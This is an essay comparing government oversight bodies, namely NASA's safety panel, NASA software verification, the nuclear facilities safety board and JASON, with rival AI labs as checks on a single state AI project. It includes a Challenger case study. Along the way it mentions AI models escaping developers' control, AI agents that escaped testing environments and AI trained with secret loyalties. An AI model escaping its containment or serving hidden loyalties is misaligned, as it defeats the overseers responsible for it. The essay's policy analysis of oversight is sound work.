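# Independent oversight bodies inside government technology programs, and whether they could replace rival AI labs as checks

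## The four bodies and the question about AI

An oversight body is a group appointed to review a government program from outside its chain of command, though the same government pays for both. Four such reviewers in the United States have long records: NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews crewed spaceflight; NASA's facility for checking mission software; the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews nuclear weapons production; and JASON, a group of scientists who study technical questions for federal agencies under contract and have reviewed defense science for more than sixty years.

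The four bodies' records bear on whether an appointed body could find the errors that rival AI labs now find, and whether a government AI project would heed its warnings. Heeding a warning here means changing a decision, a design or a budget because of it, not just acknowledging it. A rival lab is a separate developer with its own staff, methods and frontier models. It can probe a competitor's released model for faults, or try to reproduce a claimed result and fail. Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI systems, but some people have proposed that a state merge or take over this work in a single project, which would eliminate the rivals.

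No government had created such a project by December 2026. In both the United States and China, separate companies still build the leading models and compete for customers. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, but even that plan would have paid the leading AI companies under contract without replacing them. The closest existing program is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Department of Energy is joining its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. The order does not merge the companies or end their separate work on frontier models. Evidence on how an overseer would fare inside a single project therefore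 has to come from other technologies.

### Who they are and what they can do

After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967, Congress chartered the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA's Administrator on safety (the panel's own reports give the year as 1968). NASA described this origin in *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003), a release it issued when the members quit together after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The Administrator appoints the members, and NASA covers the costs. The panel meets quarterly, visits NASA centers, questions managers and astronauts, and reports every year to the Administrator and to Congress. It cannot stop a launch, but it can keep a recommendation on a published list until its members are satisfied. An important limit on its ability to find errors is that members "normally do not engage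 in specialized studies or detailed technical analyses", according to the NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025); they judge how NASA handles risk and leave the engineering calculations to others.

NASA's software checkers do look at the engineering. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission and then the National Research Council made recommendations that led NASA to found its Independent Verification and Validation program in 1993. Verification means checking whether software meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it will do what the mission needs. The program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, is part of the agency it checks. Its director reports to NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, according to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, while the Goddard Space Flight Center handles administration. A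 central support budget funds the program, although projects may also pay for services directly. NASA's engineering rules require the review for its most important projects and any others the safety chief selects. The program reports its findings to the managers who run the missions.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Department of Energy and its predecessors had put weapons production ahead of safety for decades, and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that the department could police itself. The board has a staff of about 110 and reviews about 100 facilities at ten sites. The President appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for the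 department or have a significant financial tie to it or its contractors. Congress funds the board directly.

On paper, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the strongest of the four. Its statute (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023) lets it subpoena witnesses, post inspectors at the plants and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy. It also has a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work. Its most important power is to issue formal recommendations, which the Secretary must accept or reject in writing, normally within 45 days of publication. If the Secretary rejects one, the board reaffirms or revises it, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. The board cannot fine anyone, and the statute bars it from delaying construction of a plant.

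The board needs enough members and the department's cooperation to use those powers. Most formal action requires a quorum of three members, but the board has had only one member since October 2025, as Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its difficulties in getting information were "the most significant in its history". Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

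Unlike the other three bodies, JASON has no standing program to watch. Its scientists have advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1959, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, according to Wright (2019), in *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call*. The agency that sponsors a study pays for it and usually sets the question. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, reported that the non-profit MITRE Corporation held a master contract and that each study was a small task order under it. JASON chooses its own members. In 2002, Physics World reported, it refused to let the Pentagon research agency that then oversaw it decide on new ones.

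JASON has no legal power to demand documents or replies from anyone. Many of its studies are classified, and sponsors can withhold the rest. For example, Aftergood noted that the Department of Agriculture had refused to release an unclassified 2016 report on ways of estimating crop production. The group is still active. In March 2026 it completed a study of how the plutonium cores of American warheads age (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*).

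| | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | NASA software verification program | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event behind it | Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Challenger accident, 1986; founded 1993 | Distrust of weapons plants after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl; founded 1988 | Sputnik, 1957; at work since 1959 |
| What it reviews | Safety and safety culture across NASA | Critical software on NASA missions | About 100 defense nuclear facilities | The question a sponsor sets |
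| Who picks its people | NASA's Administrator | NASA | The President, with Senate consent | JASON's own members |
| Who pays | NASA | NASA's central support budget, sometimes the projects | Congress, by yearly appropriation | The sponsor |
| What it may demand | Nothing binding | Review is compulsory for major projects | Access, testimony, reports, a written yes or no | Nothing beyond the contract |
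| What it publishes | Annual reports; holds public meetings | Findings go to mission managers | Recommendations and regular site reports | Some studies; many are classified |

Among the four bodies, stronger legal powers do not come with more freedom to choose members. JASON has the least legal power over the agencies it advises but the most freedom to choose its members. The nuclear safety board can subpoena contractors but cannot fill its own vacancies.

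### What independence consists of

"Independent" is a vague word, and software engineers have done more than most to define it. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, maintains a standard for verification and validation, number 1012. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), divides independence into three parts, and NASA still uses the same three in its *IV&V Overview*.

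Technical independence means the reviewers did not help build the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organization, decide what to examine and when, and can report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means someone other than the developer controls their budget, so the developer cannot spend the review money on a late project. For panels and boards, these criteria mean choosing their own methods and questions, reporting outside the program's management, and having money the program does not control.

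A body can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. A National Research Council committee that studied the shuttle's software described a clear example in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had separate management, since it reported to the center's director and not to the shuttle program, but part of its money for this work came from the shuttle program. The committee contrasted this with the Navy's Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, with management, money and technical work all kept separate. The Trident case shows that a government can get a real second opinion from within.

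However, the Air Force told the same committee that the farther a checking team sat from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them. An overseer of a fast-moving AI project would face the same tradeoff between separation and speed.

Even when a program doesn't control its oversight body's budget, the politicians above the program may. NASA's missions do not control the verification program's main budget, but the White House's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the Fairmont facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*). In January 2026 Congress rejected almost all of the cuts proposed for NASA as a whole, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2026).

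The software standard assumes that a reviewer has access to information and the power to compel a reply, but an oversight body may have to fight for both. Even with its own staff and budget, a reviewer can find very little without documents. Access varies widely between the bodies. The Department of Energy typically gives the nuclear safety board more than 3,000 documents a year, according to department official Sosson (2026) in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, while JASON depends on its sponsors for any inside information. If nobody obliges a program to answer a warning, the program can ignore it without consequence. Requiring a reply falls far short of requiring a change, but a written refusal at least puts a name and a reason on record.

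An adviser gives its judgment and leaves the decision to those in charge. A regulator, by contrast, sets binding rules and can punish violators or withhold permission to proceed. An inspector general audits and investigates an agency's operations, including waste and misconduct, and reports to the agency's head and to the legislature.

None of the four bodies is a regulator. Even the nuclear safety board only advises a Secretary whom the statute describes as both "operator and regulator" of the plants, so the official responsible for production also makes the safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general oversees the board. In 2018 the inspector general and the National Academy of Public Administration each assessed the board and, according to GAO, attributed its declining effectiveness mainly to conflict among its members.

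### Why a second check can add little

Suppose two friends separately look up when the last train leaves, and both find 11:40 because they used the same out-of-date timetable. The second friend's check took as much effort as the first's, but it did nothing to confirm the time. If one of them had asked at the station instead, they would probably have discovered the mistake.

This is correlated error, a tendency of two checks to miss the same faults, so that the second adds less than it seems to. It can occur even when both checkers are careful, honest and very good at catching other mistakes. The second check's value depends on whether it is likely to catch what the first misses, and simple arithmetic gives the amount of protection lost when it is not.

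Because of this danger, the engineers at IEEE warned against relying on checkers from inside the developer's own organization, who may share the assumptions that hid the error from the developers. They recommend using separate people with separate tools. Where a separate tool would cost too much, they say the checkers should first test the shared one for faults that could hide faults in the product.

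Rival AI labs meet much of that standard without being designed to, since each has its own staff and trains its own models. But they read the same papers and hire from one another, so their errors surely overlap somewhat. An appointed overseer would find the standard harder to meet. Once the labs had merged, most of the people qualified to check the project would work for it or have recently left, and the overseer might well have to borrow the project's computers and tests to check anything.

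## Three views on replacing rival AI labs with an overseer

Most writing on a single government AI project is about whether to have one. The debate is mostly over whether the project would beat China, keep its secrets or hand too much power to a few people, and much less over who would find its mistakes. Hardly anyone has directly compared an appointed overseer with the rival labs that a merger would eliminate. Some of the existing arguments imply that an appointed body could do the rivals' work, while others imply that only a real competitor could. A government could also keep competing teams inside the project and add an overseer.

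### The case for an appointed body

A rival lab can examine a competitor's model once the competitor sells access to it, but that may be too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a catastrophe could begin during training or while only the developers were using a new model. A spy could steal the model, an insider could misuse it, or it could escape its developers' control. Competitors would probably learn of any of these from the news. A reviewer with a security clearance and a right of entry could see the test results while there was still time to stop the work.

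Labs have also become more secretive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that developers were keeping secret the kind of key methods they had published a couple of years earlier. A rival trying to reproduce a result must therefore guess how its competitor got it, whereas an overseer could read the code. If the rival's attempt fails, nobody can be sure whether the original result or the copy was wrong.

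Aschenbrenner also feared that competition between the labs, which he described as startups, would push them all to rush through an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. The leading country might want to use a few months of its lead to work on safety, but separate companies would all have to agree to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of Anthropic's safety policy, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, and no domestic competitor would overtake it when it stopped. Research publicized by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy also found that competition can make the race for artificial general intelligence less safe. The salaries of an overseer's members, by contrast, would not depend on when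 or whether the model was released.

The racing argument shows that competition makes each lab more careless with its own model, but a lab in a hurry may still be very keen to find faults in someone else's. One has to weigh the danger of racing against the faults that rivals find in each other's models.

A more direct objection is that the rivals are not very separate. They copy methods that work and sometimes cooperate openly. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Such cooperation can spread a mistaken assumption to all three companies as quickly as a good safeguard.

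Hastings-Woodhouse describes in some detail how an appointed body might work. An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a new model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The board would vote before training began, after the first and largest phase of training, before staff started using the model, and each time they wanted to give it access to more systems or data. At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work could continue only if a supermajority agreed. The board would have the same access to data centers, information and personnel as the contractors on site.

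Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments to the proposed AI board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose founding law requires members to have expertise in nuclear safety. That board can only advise, but the AI board would have a veto. Its powers would be closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors. None of the four bodies in this history has had a veto, so their records can show how well outsiders find faults and keep their access, but are a weaker guide to what happens when outsiders have a veto.

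Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board to limit the damage if the government centralizes AI development, but takes no position on whether it should, and does not claim that a board would find as many errors as rival labs do. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes two large difficulties. The first is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses would probably be necessary. The second is that people disagree far more about what counts as expertise in AI risk than in nuclear safety. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Many of the labs' own staff would have joined the project, so board members might have to come from the government's small AI testing center and from non-profits such as METR, which evaluates frontier models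 for dangerous abilities.

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of a single project, but the argument is for consolidation in general. It relies on the institutions that already restrain the American military, such as the courts, Congress and generals who would refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner points out that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's arsenal in check. This is a good reply to people who fear that a government would misuse powerful AI, but these institutions are little help with technical mistakes, since a judge or a general has no way of noticing that a training method is unsound. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide some checks and balances and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would function.

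Aschenbrenner also unintentionally gives a reason to doubt an appointed board. The chapter describes an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week and leaders must make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Ordinary regulation, which takes years of careful evaluation, would be too slow. A board that hears safety cases and votes on them might well be too slow as well. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for robust oversight of a national project because traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this", but it also recommends balancing that oversight against the need to move fast.

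Calls for more government control continued through 2026. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. This objection is about ownership, and a new owner could make the same technical mistakes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to discussing overseers in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's summary of its framework,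 also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says each frontier developer should engage at least one independent evaluator.

Amodei would give appointed reviewers real power but leave the companies separate, so the reviewers would add to the rivals' scrutiny of each other without replacing it. Someone can accept every argument that an overseer is useful and still think an overseer alone is not enough.

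### The case for keeping rivals

People who have to make a method work learn things about it that readers of its documentation do not. Suppose a lab reports that a new kind of training stops its model from deceiving users. A reviewer can check the statistics and ask for more tests. A rival that uses the method on its own model may find that the deception comes back a month later, because the two models differ in a way nobody thought mattered. The rival's engineers would discover this because they relied on the lab's claim, even though they never set out to review it.

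This is probably the best reason to think that a reviewer cannot replace a competitor. An overseer could build its own system to get the same experience, but a frontier model needs an enormous amount of computing power and hundreds of skilled people. An overseer with those resources would effectively be a second AI project.

Forethought, a group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, observes in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competition gives companies reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If the labs merged, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. For example, Forethought worries that someone could train an AI system to have a secret loyalty to a particular person or faction, and would be more likely to get away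 with it if there were fewer independent experts.

Forethought discusses several checks that a single project could have of its own, but considers them less robust than real competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that ignores a fault exposed by a rival may lose customers to that rival, while a government project that ignores its overseer loses nothing right away, and its leaders may be able to change the rules that established the overseer. Forethought has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a centralized project from disregarding its checks once it had become hugely powerful.

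Merging the labs would also tie the project more closely to the government. As Forethought notes, there is only one President, and a President can pay much closer attention to one project than to five. If the overseer's members were also presidential appointees, they would owe their positions to a politician with a large stake in the project's success. A rival company doesn't depend on the project's sponsor for its budget or its leaders' jobs.

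This argument applies less directly to rival labs as finders of technical error, because Forethought's main worry is the concentration of power, and malpractice differs from honest mistakes. Skilled people with a reason to look would presumably find some of both. But Forethought expects competition to produce safer systems only to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference, which is a demanding condition when the fault is subtle. Forethought also calls the overall effect of centralization very unclear and only leans toward thinking it harmful. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at under 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

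The profit motive encourages a lab to expose a fault that only its competitor has. If its own models share the fault, publicity would hurt both companies and might prompt regulators to act against the whole industry. Rivals therefore have the least reason to disclose the errors they share, which are also the ones they are least likely to notice.

Several other opponents of a single project have said little about overseers. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright state ownership and softer arrangements in which the government takes shares in AI companies. He describes markets as a discovery process in which firms try different ideas and find out which work. Under nationalization, officials would choose which technical solutions to develop. His argument is about innovation, but it also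 applies to finding errors, because if the government backs one approach and the others die out, nobody can show that another would have been safer.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) is mainly about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every task. They argue that both countries would be better off holding back, and would race only if each expected the other to. They propose a verifiable international agreement rather than defending competition between companies. They also argue that a racing state works quickly and in secret, which leaves too little time and transparency for adequate political oversight. Fear of losing such a race is also the most likely reason for a government to merge the labs, so an overseer might have to start work under these conditions.

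Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject what they call the "Monopoly Strategy" because of how rival states would respond. Satellites could easily spot a huge American computing site, and China would not wait for the project to succeed. It might sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strike the data centers. In their account, foreign governments restrain a reckless project by threatening to cripple it. This threat is a kind of check, but a saboteur has no interest in helping the engineers find their mistakes, and the project would have a strong reason to hide them.

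### Competing teams inside one project

The third possibility is to merge the labs under one government and one security system but keep two or more teams building separate models, with an overseer above them. Each team would know things from building models that an outside reviewer would not. Each could see the other teams' code and failed experiments, which commercial rivals hide. The overseer would handle problems the teams were likely to leave alone, such as faults they shared or a decision by the project's leaders to press ahead regardless.

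The US government has long funded two competing nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, which sets a precedent for this arrangement. It is hard to find anyone who has argued for the full arrangement in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, suggesting that the project give each line of safety research its own team because nobody yet knows which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This would make the project less dependent on any one approach, but the teams would be pursuing different research rather than building rival models and attacking each other's work. A merger would also remove the dissenters when most people had become convinced, which is when a shared mistake would be hardest to spot.

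To get real competition, the government would have to give each team its own leaders and enough computing power to train a frontier model. It would also have to reward people for finding faults in the other team's work as well as for improving their own. This would be expensive, and splitting the chips between teams would lose some of the speed gained by pooling them, which is one of the main reasons to merge the labs. If the project were falling behind China, its director would be tempted to close the weaker team and give its chips to the stronger one, so the teams would stay independent only as long as someone above the director was willing to protect them.

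Forethought warns that separate teams within a single project could still race each other, which would bring back the problem that centralization was supposed to solve. If the director rewarded whichever team reached a new capability first, both would have a reason to skimp on testing, just as companies do. An overseer with the power to hold both teams to the same tests might prevent that. This is perhaps the strongest reason to combine the two checks, because a competing team would look for faults while the overseer kept the competition from becoming reckless.

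Some versions stop short of a full merger. Forethought mentions a central project that would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Skilled people outside the project would then still have working knowledge of its models. But because the companies would build on those models, they would inherit any error from the first stage. Forethought also suggests keeping the labs separate but requiring a central body's approval before they train a much more capable system. That is closer to Amodei's plan than to a single project.

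Several governments could also share one project. Aschenbrenner thinks a coalition of democracies would provide useful checks on how its members used superintelligence. In a January 2026 note for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*, William MacAskill tentatively judged an international AGI project feasible and desirable, and drafted a treaty for one. He was writing about consolidation rather than overseers, but partner governments with their own experts might be harder to silence than a panel that answers to one government, though they would all be relying on the same model.

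### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and some of those facts can be found by looking at other technologies. An overseer would be a fair replacement for rival labs if it did about as well as they do, even if it didn't catch everything.

The case for an appointed body is strong only if programs usually heed warnings or the overseer can compel them to. Katzke and Futerman show how a sensible government might believe a warning and still carry on. In their example, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that they will lose control of a superintelligence if they build it. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they regard as equally bad. Leaders who care most about national survival will go ahead, even if an overseer has correctly warned them of the 10 percent risk. Hendrycks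 and colleagues likewise expect that officials in a race might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A program can ignore a rival's warnings too, but the rival can also apply pressure by publishing the fault or selling a product without it.

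A program may disable its overseer by cutting its budget, leaving seats empty, withholding documents or changing whom its staff report to. Reporting lines can shift easily. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This isn't yet a case of a program capturing its overseer, because the White House doesn't run an AI project that the center reviews. If the center were overseeing a single AI project under the President, the same request would be capture.

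A basis in statute would presumably help an overseer last, since a President can abolish a body he created by announcement. In October President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, but the group has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Private checks are also exposed to government pressure. One of the four officials, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Whatever its merits, an investigation like this can make work difficult for a rival lab or outside evaluator that the government cannot defund.

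A panel can be right that managers are overworked and communication is poor and still miss the defect that causes the accident. Rival labs work on models directly, so an overseer that studied only management would leave most of their work undone. Of the four bodies, NASA's software checkers come closest to examining the product itself. To do the same for AI, the government would need people who understand frontier models. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding that expertise now.

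Overseers may drift toward the assumptions of the program they review, a problem called co-optation. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because reviewers who spend years with the same engineers may come to see the same risks as normal. Commercial rivals have less reason to think well of each other's work. In AI, the small supply of qualified people makes co-optation worse and also leads to disputes over who is independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. An overseer could take no money from the project and still share beliefs with the people it reviews, or appear to.

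The value of rival labs as checks on each other depends on whether they make different mistakes. If the leading labs use similar methods and overlook the same faults, merging them would lose less than defenders of competition suppose, and even a mediocre overseer with full access might make up for the loss. An appointed body would have much more to replace if each lab regularly catches what the others miss. Whether mistakes differ also determines how much competing teams could contribute inside a single project, where they would share an employer and quite possibly data and tools.

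## NASA's safety panel and the Space Shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, killing seven astronauts each time. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was reviewing the program in both periods. Many of its members had held senior posts in airlines, aerospace companies or laboratories, and in 1985 alone they held 54 fact-finding sessions at NASA centers, contractors' plants and other sites. But the panel could not make NASA act, so its annual reports and NASA's written replies are a good record of how a program responds to advice it is free to refuse.

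NASA took some of the panel's advice, often years late and often only after an accident. Taking more of it would probably not have saved either crew, because the report the panel finished just before each accident did not include the fault that destroyed the shuttle among its main findings.

### Warnings before Challenger

The shuttle first flew in 1981, and by 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 launches a year. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought this was a long way off. Its *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1984* (1985) advised NASA to stop advertising the shuttle as "operational" in the airline sense of the word. Every launch had led to many unexpected repairs, replacement parts and design changes, and the panel doubted that flights would become routine for another five to ten years. The label mattered because it could let managers treat a surprise as a maintenance job, when managers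 of an experimental vehicle are supposed to understand a surprise before they fly again. The panel also warned that repeated success breeds complacency.

Spare parts were another constant worry. Kennedy Space Center had so few that technicians took working components out of one orbiter to launch another. This wasted time and meant taking apart a vehicle that had already passed its checks.

The members finished their next report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1985* (1986), just before Challenger's last flight. They now thought 12 to 15 launches a year would be difficult but attainable. That was still too optimistic, and in their *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1986* (1987), they agreed with a National Research Council panel that the three remaining orbiters could manage at most ten flights a year.

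NASA meanwhile kept pressing for more flights. In August 1985 the contractor that prepared shuttles at Kennedy had 6,100 employees, and overtime was 10 to 15 percent, with much higher rates in some critical areas. Workers told the panel they were under heavy pressure to accept the extra hours. But the panel published these figures only in 1987, after a six-man team had interviewed 48 technicians and quality inspectors. It called these interviews a departure from its normal fact-finding. The panel had called safety practices at Kennedy praiseworthy in the report it finished just before the accident.

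Panel members sometimes defended the program in public. After a computer shut down Discovery's engines on the launch pad in June 1984, the panel's chairman, John Brizendine, wrote to a Senate subcommittee to correct what he considered misleading press coverage. He correctly said that the computer had detected a mismatch in the engine signals and stopped the launch as designed. But he also pointed out that the shuttle's safety record was "100 percent thus far", which was very weak evidence after about a dozen flights.

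Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported in 1987 that NASA had accepted the panel's view of the shuttle as a developmental vehicle only after the Challenger accident. The panel had also repeatedly proposed that a single office at headquarters run the shuttle. A NASA committee was still studying that idea at the end of 1984, and NASA put a shuttle director in charge at headquarters only after the accident.

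The panel had somewhat more success with hardware. The shuttle's main engines could run at 104 or 109 percent of their original rated thrust, and the panel's members thought the higher setting left too little margin. NASA had begun a three-phase program to improve the engines but dropped the third phase in 1984 because of tight budgets. The panel then asked NASA to stay at 104 percent unless a mission required more. After Challenger, NASA limited the engines to 104 percent except in emergencies and ruled out routine flights at 109 percent before 1993.

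The brakes took longer to fix. The panel had raised them in its reports since 1981, and they gave trouble on nearly all of the first 21 flights. In December 1985 NASA agreed to buy stronger carbon brakes, although shuttle managers doubted that they would have the money. After the Challenger accident, NASA found about $9 million for the work. By then the presidential commission investigating the accident had made its own recommendation about the landing gear, and the panel observed that NASA's response to the commission appeared to meet the intent of the panel's earlier advice. After seven deaths, a presidential commission's request was much harder for NASA to put off than its own advisers' requests had been.

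### The booster joint

A different problem destroyed Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the stacked steel segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. On a cold January morning, the rings in one joint failed to seal, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a faulty joint design in the shuttle's boosters. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept what early tests implied about the joint. NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgment that the design was unacceptable. Managers at both organizations first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

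NASA's engineers kept a list of components that did not meet the shuttle's fail-safe requirement and whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Each needed a waiver before it could fly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used the booster joint's entry, dated December 17, 1982, as its example of how the system worked.

Yet the panel did not mention O-ring erosion in its booster findings of January 1985 and January 1986. Both times it concentrated on a lighter booster case, made of wound filament instead of steel, that NASA was preparing for launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In the second report it also asked for careful checks of the bolts that held the boosters down before launch. The panel worried about the filament case's strength near the joints between its segments because a test article had failed early. It told NASA not to launch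 with the new case until engineers had resolved the problem with a high level of confidence. This was about as close as an advisory panel can come to refusing permission, but the filament-wound booster never flew.

In June 1984, the panel reviewed the filament-wound case with Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, and another contractor, Hercules. One member went to Thiokol again in July 1985 with an accident investigation team. The members were presumably talking to people who knew about the O-rings, but they had come to discuss something else.

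The Rogers Commission found that as the joint problems grew more frequent and more serious, NASA minimized them in management briefings and reports. This probably explains much of the panel's silence. Its members learned about the program largely through briefings and reviews, so they were unlikely to hear about a fault that managers had decided was tolerable. An AI overseer that relied on presentations from the project's leaders would have the same weakness. A rival lab could avoid it by testing the released model itself.

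If NASA had followed every recommendation the panel made before January 28, 1986, it would have flown less often, with more spare parts and fewer exhausted workers. This could have helped indirectly, because managers under less pressure might have listened more carefully to the engineers who worried about launching in the cold. But none of the panel's booster recommendations would have stopped NASA from flying the steel boosters.

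After the accident drew attention to the joint, the panel discussed it in detail. One member served as its observer on a National Research Council group reviewing the redesign, which added a third O-ring and a feature to stop the joint from opening under pressure. The panel considered this a marked improvement. It also pointed out that NASA was taking more risk by reusing 72 existing steel forgings. NASA reused them because making new ones for a better design would have delayed the next flight by three to five years. The members had the ability to make such useful engineering judgments before the accident, but they lacked the information and a reason to examine the joint.

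### Why a closed finding may not be a heeded one

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel kept a list of its recommendations and marked each one open or closed. NASA answered the panel's January 1986 report in three letters between September 1986 and February 1987, when the agency was already under heavy pressure to improve. In its next annual report, the panel listed 28 items about the shuttle. It marked 20 as closed and 7 as open, and one has no legible status.

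The closure rate of about 70 percent overstates the panel's success. The panel defined closed items as those on which actions were "both planned and essentially completed". It closed four of the 20 because NASA had canceled, suspended, mothballed or indefinitely postponed the equipment or project. On another seven, work was still under way, delayed or only planned. The remaining nine include explanations and refusals as well as real changes.

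| What the panel asked for | NASA's answer | Panel's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the tape units that load the landing program into the flight computers | On indefinite hold, for lack of money | Closed |
| Complete a fatigue analysis of the wing structure | Deferred to fiscal 1988, for lack of money | Open |
| Build enough training aircraft for the astronauts | Making plans to buy a fourth | Closed |
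| Put future engine improvements into flight engines as soon as possible | Tests delayed, perhaps until late 1988 | Closed |
| Give high priority to spare parts | In work | Closed |
| Study better data systems for launch preparation | In work | Open |
| Explain why automatic landings are not in use | Astronauts land more consistently by hand | Closed |

The tape units are the clearest case of the panel closing a finding even though NASA had not followed its advice. The panel had called them a critical flight-safety item because the crew would need one to load the landing program if they had to abort a mission. NASA declined to pay for the upgrade, and the panel closed the item. NASA did act on the finding about the brakes, agreeing with the panel and finding the money for new ones, but that finding stayed open because the new brakes were not ready.

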